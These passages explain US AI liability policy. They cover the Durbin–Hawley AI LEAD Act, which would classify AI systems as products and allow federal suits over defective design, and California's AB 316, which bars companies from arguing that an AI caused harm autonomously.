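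The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would extend liability instead. It would classify AI systems as products, settling whether software counts as one, and let people sue developers under federal law for harm caused by a defective design or an inadequate warning. Companies' reactions to the bill would also distinguish the two explanations for industry opposition better than reactions to any state bill can, because it is federal but mainly imposes liability. Companies that fear lawsuits would have reason to fight it, but in principle those that object only to state rules would not.

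Congress had still not enacted a federal framework for AI when OpenAI made its appeal in September 2026. Since January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives the example of a patient whose illness an AI system misdiagnoses. The patient would still have to prove her case, but the company couldn't use that defence.
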